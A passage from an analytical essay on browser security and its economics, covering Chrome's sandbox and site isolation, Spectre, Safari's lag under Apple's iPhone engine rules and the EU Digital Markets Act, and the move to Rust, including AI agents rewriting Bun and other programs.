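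Evans and McCoy said VUPEN had used a flaw in Flash that affected all browsers. It hardly mattered to users that the flaw was in Flash, because Chrome came with it. Google and Adobe were by then working on a version of Flash that would run inside Chrome's main sandbox, more than three years after Google had left plug-ins outside it.

Later contests suggest that attacks did become harder. Childs (2017) recalled in *Pwn2Own* that a single bug in Apple's QuickTime was enough at the first contest. In 2016 a team needed four bugs in products from three companies to get through Chrome and take full control of Windows. Childs worked for the organiser and was answering critics who called the event "security theater", but readers can check the bug counts for themselves.

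#### Comparisons that vendors paid for

Browser makers also commissioned tests, which were less helpful. In a 2009 study sponsored by Microsoft, the testing company NSS Labs found that Internet Explorer 8 caught 81% of a set of malicious links, against 27% for Firefox 3 and 7% for Chrome 2. Microsoft's *Internet Explorer 8 Offers Better Protection against Socially Engineered Malware Threats* (2009) advertised the product as the number one browser for malware protection.

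Datamation pointed out that each link in the test led to a harmful program that the user would have to be tricked into downloading and running, and the browser scored a point for catching it. The test didn't cover flaws in the browser itself, which Chrome's sandbox was meant to address. NSS Labs ran a similar test in September 2010, and Chrome again scored in the low single digits. Microsoft paid for that test too, though the report didn't disclose it, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IE Scores Highest Against Social Malware* (2010).

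Google commissioned its own comparison in 2011, hiring the security firm Accuvant to assess Chrome, Internet Explorer 9 and Firefox 5. Accuvant's team, which included Miller, examined defences against attacks on the browser, including sandboxes, and placed Chrome first. In *Showcase Showdown*, team members Moyer and Smith summarise the work and list the versions tested. Accuvant disclosed that Google had commissioned the comparison. Microsoft responded by citing NSS Labs, and Lifehacker wrote that there was "plenty of scepticism to go around".

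Both results could well have been correct. Attackers could compromise a computer by tricking its user into running a fake video player or by exploiting a bug when the user visited a web page, and each company had paid for a test of the danger its own browser handled better. Experts could learn something from both studies by reading the methods, but other people saw only that each browser had a study ranking it first.

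Raw counts of flaws were also hard to interpret. In 2012 Rik Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro argued against telling people to leave Internet Explorer, citing a count of 275 new flaws in Chrome during 2011, far more than in Firefox. Krebs on Security (2012) instead counted the days on which attackers were exploiting flaws that had no fix, and found at least 89 for Internet Explorer in 19 months. This seems the better measure of danger to users, though it also depends on which browsers attackers choose to target.

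#### The German agency's advice

In February 2012, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which did not sell a browser, advised Windows users to choose one with a sandbox and named Chrome as the browser that implemented this protection most consistently. It also approved of Chrome's automatic updates, which covered Flash, according to Google's *German Federal Office of Information Security recommends Chrome* (2012) and the company's German announcement (Google, 2012).

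A public agency with specialists could judge the design for people who couldn't. But the advice came only three months before Chrome took the lead worldwide, so it can't explain the earlier growth. In Germany, Chrome then had about 14% of the market, while Firefox, which had no sandbox, had about 51%, according to CIO's *German gov't endorses Chrome most secure browser*.

BSI (2020) later advised browser makers more broadly that protections should be on by default, easy to use and out of the user's way, or people will ignore them or switch them off. It also warned that users who find a function missing may move to a less secure browser that has it.

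### How the rivals followed

Microsoft started first, introducing Protected Mode in Internet Explorer 7 for Windows Vista in 2006. Protected Mode stopped a hijacked browser from writing to most of the user's files but not from reading them and sending them away. Internet Explorer 8, released in 2009, ran tabs in separate processes but kept the same Protected Mode. In 2012, Internet Explorer 10 added a stricter version that also limited reading. Microsoft left it off by default on the ordinary desktop because many existing add-ons couldn't run in it.

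WebKit2, which Apple announced in April 2010, built the split between browser and page into WebKit itself, so other programs using WebKit could have it too. Safari adopted WebKit2 in July 2011, with a sandbox around web pages on that year's version of the Mac operating system. In 2009, Miller had described attacking Safari on a Mac as easy. By 2014, a contestant at Pwn2Own needed a way out of the sandbox as well as a bug in the browser, and the attack took three months to perfect, according to Fortune's *Chinese hacker cracks Safari, wins $62.5K, praises Apple's security* (2014).

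Firefox did not begin giving ordinary users a separate process for web pages until August 2016. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind it, had started the work in 2009 and moved plug-ins into their own process in 2010, which kept a Flash crash from taking down the browser. Late in 2011 it put the larger project on hold in favour of quicker ways to make Firefox more responsive. Around the same time, it replied publicly to the Accuvant study that sandboxing was a useful tool it was "investigating".

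The main obstacle was add-ons, the small programs that let people change almost anything about Firefox and were a large part of its appeal. Many reached directly into the contents of a page, which worked only because the page and the browser shared one process. Moving the page into a separate process would break those add-ons until Mozilla built a workaround or their developers, often volunteers, rewrote them. Chrome was newer and avoided this problem. It had no add-on system in 2008, so Google could design one later to fit its separate processes.

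Mozilla was also under little pressure from its users, who had mostly stayed through Chrome's first years. It eventually released the new design to a small group of users without add-ons, then gradually extended it to others. At first, the separate process mainly made Firefox more responsive, and Mozilla tightened the sandbox around it in later releases.

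## Site isolation in browsers, 2017 to 2026

Chrome's 2008 sandbox kept a hijacked rendering engine away from the files on a user's computer, but it did little to protect one web site from another. Ten years later Google fixed most of this weakness with site isolation, which gives each web site its own operating-system process. Site isolation was harder to sell than the sandbox because it used more memory and gave users almost nothing they could see. Firefox added it three years after Chrome, and the developers of Safari's engine were still preparing for it in mid-2026.

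### What site isolation adds to a sandbox

Suppose a user who is logged in to mail.com visits evil.com. The page at evil.com loads the user's inbox in a frame, a rectangle that displays a page from another site. Without site isolation, one rendering engine may handle both pages. Browsers forbid code from one site to read another site's pages, but here the engine itself has to enforce that rule, so if evil.com exploits a bug in the engine, it can read the inbox. The sandbox doesn't help, because the inbox is already inside it. Mail.com can block other sites from framing it, but evil.com could open it in a pop-up window instead, and that window might share the same engine.

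With site isolation, the browser kernel checks the address of each frame and gives mail.com its own engine. Evil.com's engine gets only a placeholder for the frame. Each engine draws its own part of the page and another process combines the pictures, so evil.com's engine never receives an image of the inbox. A hijacked engine could still request mail.com's cookies from the kernel by identifying itself as mail.com. The kernel therefore records which site each engine serves, rejects requests for any other site's data, and can shut down an engine that makes them.

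Separate engines aren't enough, because pages often load images and scripts from other sites. Evil.com could request the inbox as if it were an image. No picture would appear, but the data would have reached evil.com's engine, where an attacker might read it. Chrome now filters such replies before they arrive, blocking web pages and two common data formats. Many sites label scripts as web pages, so Chrome also inspects the beginning of each file. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that the filter blocks less than 1% of replies, whereas going by the labels alone would have blocked 20%.

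Google again gave up some protection so that existing sites would keep working. Chrome treats mail.example.com and shop.example.com as one site, so they can share an engine. Google did this because up to 13.4% of page loads used a feature that lets such addresses work together. Images, video and scripts from other sites also still reach the page that requests them.

### Five years of engineering

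For the original sandbox, Google could run several copies of an existing rendering engine. Site isolation had to divide a single page between engines, and the existing code assumed that all of a page's frames were in one process. The "find in page" command, for instance, used to search one frame after another. Now the kernel has to collect results from several engines without revealing to one site whether the word appeared on another. Printing, spellcheck, screen readers and saved passwords needed changes too. *Site Isolation*, a set of security conference slides by Oskov and Reis, lists about 30 features that the team had to update.

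The project took five years and almost 450,000 lines of new or rewritten code. About 350 people contributed, though 20 of them made 72% of the changes. Researchers had already built experimental browsers that separated sites, but Google built a version that worked with the rest of the web and ran fast enough for ordinary users.

### What it cost users and what they got

Google measured the overhead of site isolation by comparing equal-sized groups of Windows users with and without it for two weeks in October 2018. In the table, the memory percentiles rank users by how much memory their browsers used, and the page-load percentiles rank page loads from fastest to slowest.

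| | Without site isolation | With site isolation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 | 43.5% |
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB | 12% |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | 8.6% |
| Time until a page starts to appear, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms | 2.25% |
| The same after pressing "back" or "forward", 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms | 28.3% |

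Reis and colleagues reported that site isolation increased Chrome's memory use by 9 to 13% and page-load time by less than 2.25%, which was less than they had expected. Each renderer process did less work and so used less memory, and frames from the same site in different tabs could share a process. Chrome also kept a spare process ready for the next page. Without it, the fastest quarter of page loads would have slowed by about 5%.

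Few people would notice an extra 10 milliseconds. The extra memory mattered more, at least on an older computer with many tabs open, and it added to what Chrome's separate processes already used. For individual pages, the increase could be much larger than the average. One gaming site that needed ten engines used 89% more memory when it was the only page open.

In return, users got little that they could see. A frame could now crash without taking down the rest of the page, but this rarely happened. The main benefit was that attackers would find it harder to get into people's email and bank accounts, but users whose accounts stayed safe couldn't tell whether site isolation had helped.

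Specialists could check much more. A researcher can test the boundary without a real attack on the engine, by using a debugger to make the engine send the same forged requests. Google's bug bounty programme covered ways around site isolation, and Oskov and Reis describe a bypass that earned its finder $8,000 and could have let an attacker run code as if it belonged to another site.

Some evidence suggests that the design worked. Reis and colleagues counted 94 bugs reported from 2014 to 2018 that let one site read another's pages, a type of bug that site isolation makes largely harmless. Google received nine such reports in the six months before the desktop launch and two in the six months after. These numbers are small, and researchers may have moved on to other targets. Site isolation doesn't protect images or other media, and after the launch 14 bugs let attackers steal them from other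 sites.

### Spectre changes the comparison

Google began using site isolation before Spectre was public knowledge. In 2017 it separated web pages from the more powerful pages belonging to browser extensions, which affected about 1% of page loads. In December 2017 it added a managed setting that let company administrators isolate sites of their choice. Isolation uses extra memory, so a company could choose to isolate its payroll system, for example, but not every site its staff visited. These companies also reported at least 24 early problems.

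In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in how processors save time by guessing. Suppose a program checks that a position is within a list before reading the item there. Instead of waiting for the check, the processor may guess that the position is valid and read ahead. If the guess was wrong, it discards the result, but by then it may have read a secret from elsewhere in memory and used it to choose which other piece of memory to load. That piece stays in the processor's fast temporary store. An attacker's program can then time reads of different pieces, find the fastest and work out the secret from it.

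The old design relied on checks inside the engine to keep sites apart, but Spectre let code on a web page get around those checks and read the engine's memory, even if the browser had no bugs. With site isolation, code on evil.com could still read its own engine's memory, but the inbox would no longer be there. Some related attacks can read across processes, and those need fixes from the makers of processors and operating systems.

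Browser makers first tried quicker remedies, such as making the clocks available to web pages less precise so that attackers would find it harder to time memory accesses. They also disabled a feature that programmers could use to build a precise clock, which disrupted web applications such as AutoCAD's. But attackers had other ways to build clocks, and could magnify the time differences until a coarse clock could detect them. Browser makers also changed how they translated web code into processor instructions. This slowed some programs by up to 15%, and Chrome's team concluded that it couldn't keep up with every variant of the attack.

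Before Spectre, the obvious alternative to site isolation was to leave Chrome as it was, which had no drawback that users would notice. After Spectre, the alternatives also slowed programs down or broke them, and they protected less than site isolation did. With site isolation on, Chrome could restore the precise clocks and remove the changes that slowed web code. Reis and colleagues say the Chrome team accepted the extra memory use because these attacks were severe and the other defences had drawbacks.

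Google had already spent years on site isolation and might well have launched it without Spectre. It also runs some of the websites whose users' accounts were at risk, which gave it a motive that most software vendors don't have. But with no deadline and with overhead that users could notice, site isolation could easily have remained an optional feature for companies for much longer.

### Default on desktops, partial on phones

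Google turned on site isolation for all sites in the desktop version of Chrome 67 in May 2018. It started with a small share of users and watched for crashes and slowdowns as it extended the feature. Over the following months, the team received about 20 reports of bugs in the new design, none serious enough to make it switch the feature off. Users didn't have to know what Spectre was or decide whether protection was worth 75 MB of memory. Few would probably have turned the feature on if they had needed to find the setting themselves.

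Site isolation was harder on phones because they have less memory and because people tend to have one active tab, which leaves fewer chances for frames to share an engine. Chrome 77 for Android, released in September 2019, therefore isolated only sites where users enter passwords, and only on phones with enough memory. This covered many of the pages that an attacker would most want to read. A shopping site that a user browsed without entering a password would still share an engine with other sites.

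The phone version also gave weaker protection to the sites it did cover. It put their pages in separate processes, which was enough against Spectre, but at first it lacked some of the checks that catch a hijacked engine requesting another site's data. Chromium's *Site Isolation* lists those checks as available only on desktop computers "for the time being".

### How other browsers got it

| Browser | Site isolation on by default | How it got there |
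|---|---|---|
| Chrome on desktops | May 2018 | Google's own work over five years |
| Chrome on Android | September 2019, for password sites | The same code, with limits for phones |
| Microsoft Edge | January 2020 | Microsoft adopted Chromium's code |
| Firefox on desktops | Late 2021 | Mozilla's own work from 2018 |
| Safari | Not yet in mid-2026, as far as WebKit's public work shows | Apple's own work in WebKit |

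Microsoft avoided most of the engineering for site isolation by replacing Edge's own engine with Chromium's, which included it. It made the switch mainly so that web sites would work properly in Edge. Brave, Arc, Opera and many other browsers also use Chromium, according to a report quoted in *DMA Compliance* (Tsai, 2024). All of these companies could offer a protection that perhaps none of them would have paid 350 people to build, and that their customers probably didn't ask for.

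This route works well only for browsers that share an engine. Chromium's source code is public, but Mozilla couldn't copy site isolation into Firefox because the feature depends on how the whole engine handles pages. Chrome and Safari shared WebKit until 2013, when Google split off its own version around the time it started work on site isolation, and the two engines have diverged since. Sharing an engine also means that a flaw in Chromium's site isolation may affect every browser built on Chromium.

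Mozilla had to build site isolation itself, and it had only begun to run web pages in a separate process in 2016, after the long delay over add-ons. It still finished the work in a little over three years.

Apple's progress is harder to follow. The WebKit change *Load site-isolated cross-origin iframes in their own process* shows that by December 2022 developers were writing code to load frames from other sites in their own processes. Wilander (2025) opened a public record of the project, *Process isolation for cross-site frames (Site Isolation)*, and noted that Apple had tracked it internally "for quite some time".

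WebKit's developer guide, *Site Isolation*, describes a three-step plan: put each site's frames in a separate process, fix everything this breaks, and then fix the slowdown. In January 2025 the developers were on the second step. Most of the remaining bugs came from code that had accessed other frames directly in memory and couldn't do so once those frames were in a different process. To find such bugs, the developers ran tests from a collection of about 90,000 with site isolation off and then on, and compared the results.

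In late May 2026, Liu proposed a way to test WebKit as if site isolation were already the default (*Introduce --site-isolation-enabled-by-default*, 2026). The developers added it on 2 June. Safari probably didn't have site isolation on by default then, since the developers needed to simulate it. It isn't clear whether Apple has turned it on since.

### Why did Safari take so long?

The engineering work involved explains some of the delay. Every company that built site isolation in its own engine needed years, and WebKit has to run on iPhones, where memory is limited. Google itself settled for partial protection on phones. But the work involved can't be the whole reason. Apple has far more money than Mozilla, which had site isolation on desktops more than four years before WebKit's developers were testing it as a default. Apple could also have started with Macs, where the extra memory use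 matters less.

Weak competition is another possible reason. Apple has long required every iPhone browser, including Chrome and Firefox, to use its own engine, WebKit, as MacRumors' *Apple Now Allowing Non-WebKit Engines in EU* (2024) explains. Someone who wanted site isolation couldn't get it by changing browsers, so Apple didn't risk losing users over it.

Apple lets Mac users install browsers with any engine, so they could have switched from Safari to Chrome in 2018 or Firefox in 2021 to get site isolation. WebKit's work was slow on the Mac too, which suggests that the freedom to switch wasn't enough to make Apple catch up quickly. Chrome's sandbox hadn't drawn many people away from Firefox either.

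Most people with site isolation on their computers probably got it, like the sandbox, with a browser they used for other reasons. The iPhone rule probably matters mainly because it stops people who prefer Chrome or Firefox from getting those browsers' engine protections in the same way. Rival engines might have offered only partial site isolation on phones, as Chrome does on Android, but even that would have protected some users years earlier.

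Apple defends its WebKit requirement on security grounds. In *Using alternative browser engines in the European Union*, it says that engines are a common target because they constantly handle hostile material and have access to sensitive data. This is a fair description, and a badly maintained engine could put its users at risk. The requirement guards against that, but it also keeps out engines that are better protected than Apple's.

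#### The European Union's change

In March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law meant to open the largest technology platforms to competitors, required Apple to allow other browser engines on iPhones in the EU. Apple requires a browser that uses one to pass 90% of one standard set of web tests and 80% of another, and to be an app that its maker distributes only in the EU. The maker must fix most flaws within 30 days. The browser must also use separate processes to limit the damage from an attack, but Apple doesn't require a separate process for each site.

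More than two and a half years later, no browser maker had moved its existing EU users to its own engine, according to Open Web Advocacy's *1,000 Days Past the DMA Deadline* (2026). The group campaigns against Apple's restrictions, but Mozilla also said in November 2026 that nobody had launched an iPhone browser with a different engine. As one example of the obstacles, Mozilla said that Firefox users couldn't get the new engine through an ordinary update, according to *Apple's conditions for other iOS browser engines in the EU* (2026). They would have to install a second Firefox and move their bookmarks and passwords to it.

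Mozilla would also have to keep the WebKit version for the rest of the world. *Mozilla refuses to build an EU-only Gecko* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that Mozilla has refused to build an engine for the EU alone, arguing that Apple's rules double its development costs. *Apple's Browser Engine Ban Persists, Even Under the DMA* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an account of a 2025 workshop where Apple said that companies such as Google and Mozilla had "everything they need" and had chosen not to release their engines. Both sides may be right, since Apple does permit other engines, but a company has little reason to maintain a second browser that it can offer only in Europe, to people willing to install it from scratch.

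Japan has a similar law, and nobody had released a browser with another engine there either. In late November 2026 the European Commission called browser competition a priority and said it was in talks with Apple, according to Open Web Advocacy's *Commission Responds, Declares Browser Competition a Digital Markets Act Priority* (2026). The Commission did not say whether it would take formal action.

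Nobody yet knows whether a rival engine on the iPhone would have made Apple move faster on site isolation. WebKit's work on it was under way more than a year before the EU rule took effect, though Apple could already anticipate the rule. Since then, Apple has had to set conditions for rival engines but hasn't faced competition from them.

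## Memory-safe languages, 2019 to 2026

Sandboxes and site isolation limit what an attacker can do with a bug, while memory-safe programming languages such as Rust prevent many bugs by ruling out most errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong memory. Microsoft reported in 2019 that such errors accounted for about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year, and in 2020 the Chromium project found a similar share among its serious flaws. Google estimated that memory errors made up 75% of the flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed, according to ITPro's *Inside Google’s “promising and pragmatic” approach to fixing software development’s memory safety*.

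Google's Android is the best-documented case of a large product changing languages. Its developers adopted Rust for security and later reported that it also helped them work faster. Many other products have stayed with older languages, although the US government has asked vendors to plan a move to memory-safe ones and AI has made rewriting old code much cheaper.

### How Rust prevents memory errors

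Suppose a program in the older language C sets aside eight bytes of memory for a user's name, and the next byte records whether that user is an administrator. If a stranger sends a nine-byte name and the programmer forgot to check the length, the program copies all nine bytes, and the ninth overwrites the administrator record with a value the stranger chose. The eight bytes are called a buffer, and this error is called a buffer overflow.

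In real programs, the line that sets a buffer's size may be far from the line that fills it. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software mathematically, describes a flaw of this kind in Linux's webcam driver. The driver set aside memory based on one count, and a later step wrote more than that memory could hold.

Rust stores each buffer's length with the buffer and normally checks the position before every read or write. If a program tries to write a ninth byte to an eight-byte buffer, it stops with an error, which is disruptive but prevents an attacker from using the overflow to gain administrator access.

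Rust catches other memory errors before the program runs. Its compiler, which turns source code into a working program, enforces ownership rules. Every piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow the data, but only while the owner exists. While one part of the program is changing borrowed data, no other part may use it.

In C, one function can hold the address of the last byte in a buffer while another function shrinks the buffer. The first function can still write to that address, which now lies past the end. Rust's compiler rejects such a program because its borrowing rules forbid changing the buffer while a reference to it is in use. The same rules prevent "use-after-free" errors, in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it, when that memory may already hold an attacker's data.

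A program that controls hardware or calls a C library needs some operations that the compiler can't check. Rust programmers have to put these in blocks marked "unsafe". Memory errors can still happen in those blocks, but the marks help reviewers find the code they need to check.

### Android: new code in Rust, old code left alone

Google began accepting Rust in Android's low-level code in 2021. Memory errors then made up about 70% of Android's high-severity flaws, according to TechRadar's *Google turns to Rust to remedy Android vulnerabilities*. Google's developers increasingly used Rust for new code and mostly left the old C and C++ in place.

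Writing new code in a memory-safe language reduces the number of memory flaws because developers gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, while new code in an unsafe language keeps adding more. Suppose a hypothetical system has 1,000 undiscovered memory flaws. If developers find and fix a fifth of them each year and new code adds 200, the total stays at 1,000. If new code stops adding flaws, the total falls to 800 after one year, 640 after two and about 330 after five, even if nobody rewrites the old code in a safer language. A team that began by rewriting old code would spend much of its effort on the parts people had already tested longest.

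Android's count of memory flaws fell even faster at first, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown. Rust can't explain all of this drop, since Android accepted it only in 2021. Google was also writing new code in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe too, and using tools that catch errors in C++. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's flaws to 24% over six years, according to *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Washington think tank IFP. Vander Stoep (2025) reported for Google in *Rust in Android* that they fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The fall in the count is better evidence than the fall in the share, which could also mean that other kinds of flaw had increased.

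Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Developers had found one potential memory flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and they found it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The Rust rate is uncertain because it is based on a single flaw and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code. But even if the Rust code contained another 49 flaws, it would have 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

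The one flaw was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images. Android's memory manager leaves protected gaps around large blocks of memory, so the overflow would have caused a crash instead of giving an attacker control. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Google's experience suggests that even this code has fewer flaws than ordinary C or C++, perhaps because reviewers pay it extra attention.

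All these figures come from Google, which chose Rust and encourages others to use it. Outsiders can check some of them against Android's public source code and Google's security bulletins, but not the figures about how Google's developers work.

### From fewer flaws to faster delivery

In 2021 Google's developers called memory-safe languages the most cost-effective way to prevent memory errors. By 2025 Vander Stoep was arguing that "the safer path is now also the faster one". Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in code review. Developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Undoing a change can hold up other teams and lead to new builds, more reviews and an investigation.

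To make the comparison fairer, Google grouped changes by size and counted only those by its own Android developers, many of whom worked in both languages. But nobody assigned tasks to the languages at random. Developers may use Rust mainly for new, separate components and C++ for changes to complicated old ones, and those changes are probably riskier in any language. Some of the difference in how often changes were undone may therefore come from the tasks rather than the languages.

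Google adopted Rust in 2021, but the large improvement in review times came between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep thinks it came from the team's growing experience. Faster delivery therefore can't explain why Google started using Rust, though it may help explain why its use kept growing. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's developers added slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, after subtracting deleted lines.

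Google had other reasons to pay for the early training. Memory errors cause a significant share of the crashes people see on their phones, according to the Android Open Source Project, so a safer language also makes the product more reliable. It can also reduce the need for sandboxing. Chromium follows a "Rule of 2", which says code should do no more than two of three dangerous things: handle untrusted data, use a memory-unsafe language, and run with high privileges. Chromium's developers have replaced the code that reads PNG images, web fonts and a common data format with Rust versions, which they can run without setting up another sandboxed process.

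Rust saves time for the vendor's own developers, so the vendor can profit from adopting it even if no customer ever hears about the change. In the invented example, isolation saved the buyer's developers $10 of time, so the vendor still had to persuade the buyer to pay for it.

Not every vendor expects to save time, however. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a C program and library that many other programs use to transfer data over the internet. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026), he counted 81 security flaws the project had confirmed so far that year. A memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them (17.3%). A reader objected that this count missed the features developers never attempted because C made them too risky. Stenberg replied that curl had never held back a feature because of the language, and that good design, tests and tools made developers confident.

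Memory errors make up a similar share of flaws in curl as in Android after years of using Rust, though the two projects may count flaws differently. The commonly cited 70% share is therefore a poor guide to what a careful, mature project would gain from a memory-safe language. Still, curl's 14 flaws in about 185,000 lines of C amount to around 76 per million lines in less than a year, far more than Google found in Android's Rust code.

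### Why much software stays in C and C++

Android's approach works best for a product that adds a lot of new code. A library that has nearly stopped changing gets few new flaws in any language, and its old ones remain until somebody finds them or rewrites the code. Rewriting even a medium-sized C program by hand typically took expert Rust engineers several years of work, according to IFP, and few were available to hire. IFP repeats an outsourcing company's claim that C++ programmers outnumber Rust programmers a thousand to one. That ratio seems much too high, but an employer with a large C++ team would still have to retrain it.

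Rust also lacked some libraries and tools that developers needed. CPO Magazine's *New CISA/NSA Joint Report Reiterates Call for Memory-Safe Languages* lists this among the obstacles that US agencies acknowledged in 2025. Companies that make controls for cars or aircraft often need a compiler that an independent assessor has approved for safety-critical work. They have long been able to buy such compilers for C, but a Rust compiler called Ferrocene gained approval for cars and industrial equipment only in 2023. A company may also need approval for the libraries it uses.

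Some C++ developers might prefer to wait for a safer version of their own language. The Rust Foundation estimated in 2026 that memory safety could reach a usable C++ standard in 2029 at the earliest, and probably later, because hundreds of committee members have to agree on it. The foundation promotes Rust, a rival language, but it was also working with the C++ committee.

Customers put little pressure on vendors to switch languages, partly because they can't see which language a product uses. Claude Code is a clear example. It runs on Bun, a program that executes JavaScript, and in June 2026 Anthropic switched it to a version of Bun written in Rust. Startup became 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed", according to a post on programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). These customers were mostly developers, who are more likely than most people to care which language a product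 uses.

Much of the harm also falls on people who have no say in the choice of language. A handful of volunteers may maintain a library that thousands of companies use. IFP assumed that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million. The average loss is therefore $24,000 per flaw, eight times the cost of the fix, and most of it falls on the library's users. These assumptions are rough, but they help explain IFP's view that "market forces alone cannot solve this problem". It proposed spending $100 million to convert 100 million lines of important open-source code to Rust.

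Rust has nevertheless spread beyond Google. Dev Newsletter's *State of Rust 2026* (2026) reports that Linux's maintainers declared Rust "no longer experimental" in December 2025. The developers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, made a Rust version of sudo the default for their users in release 25.10. Sudo lets a user run commands with administrator rights, so a flaw in it can be very serious.

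### Official requests without a mandate

US agencies have urged vendors to adopt memory-safe languages but haven't required it. The National Security Agency (NSA) recommended them in November 2022. A year later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners asked vendors to publish roadmaps for removing memory flaws from their products. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023) argued that a roadmap would "signal to customers" that a vendor took responsibility for security, and it urged companies to name the senior staff in charge.

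The White House made a similar appeal in February 2024. An industry expert in Security Magazine called the policy "a tough nut to crack" and didn't expect the change to happen quickly.

In October 2024, CISA and the FBI asked vendors whose existing products used memory-unsafe languages to publish a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026, giving priority to code that faces the network or handles encryption. Crouse (2024), in *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, pointed out that the guidance was not binding. When the agencies updated the guidance in January 2025, CISA (2025) called it voluntary.

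Some companies worried anyway about the document, which listed "bad practices". *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (Livesay, 2025) reported that some people saw it as a possible first step towards making vendors legally liable for insecure software.

Nobody seems to have counted how many vendors met the deadline. The best available account, a developer's personal research note from May 2026, is weak evidence. Its author, tamnd, found no official scorecard, called compliance "voluntary and inconsistent", and reported that several large companies had mentioned memory-safety roadmaps in progress reports. About 300 organisations had signed CISA's broader Secure by Design pledge, but signing doesn't show that a company published or followed a roadmap.

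A roadmap is also a poor signal, because a vendor that doesn't intend to finish the work can write one almost as easily as a vendor that does. Customers could check for progress later, but CISA doesn't verify it, and the plan may allow many years. Vendors could also propose other methods, such as hardware that blocks memory errors. The guidance may still have helped engineers who wanted to change languages and needed an argument for their managers. It can't have caused Android's change, which began before any of these documents appeared.

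### Has AI made it cheaper to switch?

AI has made it much easier to produce a Rust version of an old program. In May 2025 this was still difficult. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) cites a test of 100 C projects in which a leading model, OpenAI's o1, solved 15% of the tasks on the first attempt and 37% when it could repair its errors. By the summer of 2026, agents were converting whole programs.

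Bun is the largest well-described example. It was mainly 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, as in C. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a long struggle with crashes and with memory leaks, which occur when a program fails to free memory it no longer needs. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, thought moving to Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year, with no time for bug fixes or new features, and says the team "never would've done that".

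Instead, Sumner ran about 64 copies of Claude at a time for 11 days. They began with a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones, and tried it on three files before converting all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The agents then fixed the compiler errors and failing tests. Sumner accepted the new code in May 2026, after it passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks.

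The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, excluding Sumner's own time. At an assumed $250,000 per engineer per year, the manual rewrite would have cost $750,000. The time saving was proportionally larger, and 11 days of disruption is much easier to accept than a year. Sumner may have overestimated the manual work, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and he was using one of its unreleased models.

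Converting Bun to Rust helped with the bugs that had bothered him. In one test, Bun's memory use after 2,000 builds of a project fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. But the conversion also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Many came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, while Rust removes the similar check from the released program, along with any useful work inside it. About 4% of the new code is in unsafe blocks, much of it for calling C and C++ libraries that Bun still uses.

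In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) converted six programs that run code in other languages. Their agents first reduced each program to a few basic features, translated that version, and then restored the other features one at a time, testing at every step. People had to step in between one and 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time.

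| Program | Original code | Reported AI cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six interpreters | 6,000 to 23,000 lines of C each | $460 to $1,780 each | Passed all the supplied tests, but only 62% to 92% of new ones |
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig | About $165,000 | Passed all its tests; 19 known faults, since fixed |
| Curl, by outsiders | 185,000 lines of C | $8,600 | A separate Rust version that the curl project has not adopted |

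Converting Bun cost about 31 cents per original line, and converting curl cost less than 5 cents. IFP's 2025 budget came to $1 per line, though that included testing and help for future users.

That extra work matters because the interpreters, which had each passed every test their agents could see, still got 8% to 38% of the unseen tests wrong. The researchers also put 20 old security flaws back into one interpreter before translating it, and the Rust version eliminated the memory errors among them. Most of the translated programs ran about 1.3 to 1.5 times slower than the originals, whereas Bun became 2% to 5% faster.

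C++ is harder to translate than C because more of a program's behaviour is implicit, such as the automatic clean-up of data. *Req2Rust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on converting seven C++ projects. Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, produced Rust that compiled every time but passed only 69.5% of the tests. The pass rate rose to 91.9% with a method that first recorded what each program had to do and then checked the translation against that record. Rust code that compiles may therefore be free of most memory errors but still behave incorrectly.

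The Rust compiler gives agents quick, specific feedback, which may make Rust a good language for them to write. Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's designers, calls it a "really good fit" in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (2026). If he is right, agents will make it easier to staff Rust projects, since a developer who knows the language less well can leave more of the writing to the agent, though someone still has to judge the result.

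Stenberg thinks conversion was never the main obstacle. He points out that the agents had curl's detailed documentation and thousands of tests to work from. During the roughly three weeks they spent on the conversion, the curl project fixed more than 200 bugs, none of which were fixed in the Rust version. Whoever maintains that version will have to keep up with about 11 changes a day or compete with a project that people have trusted for decades. Bun avoided this problem because its existing maintainers did the conversion and then stopped working on the old version.

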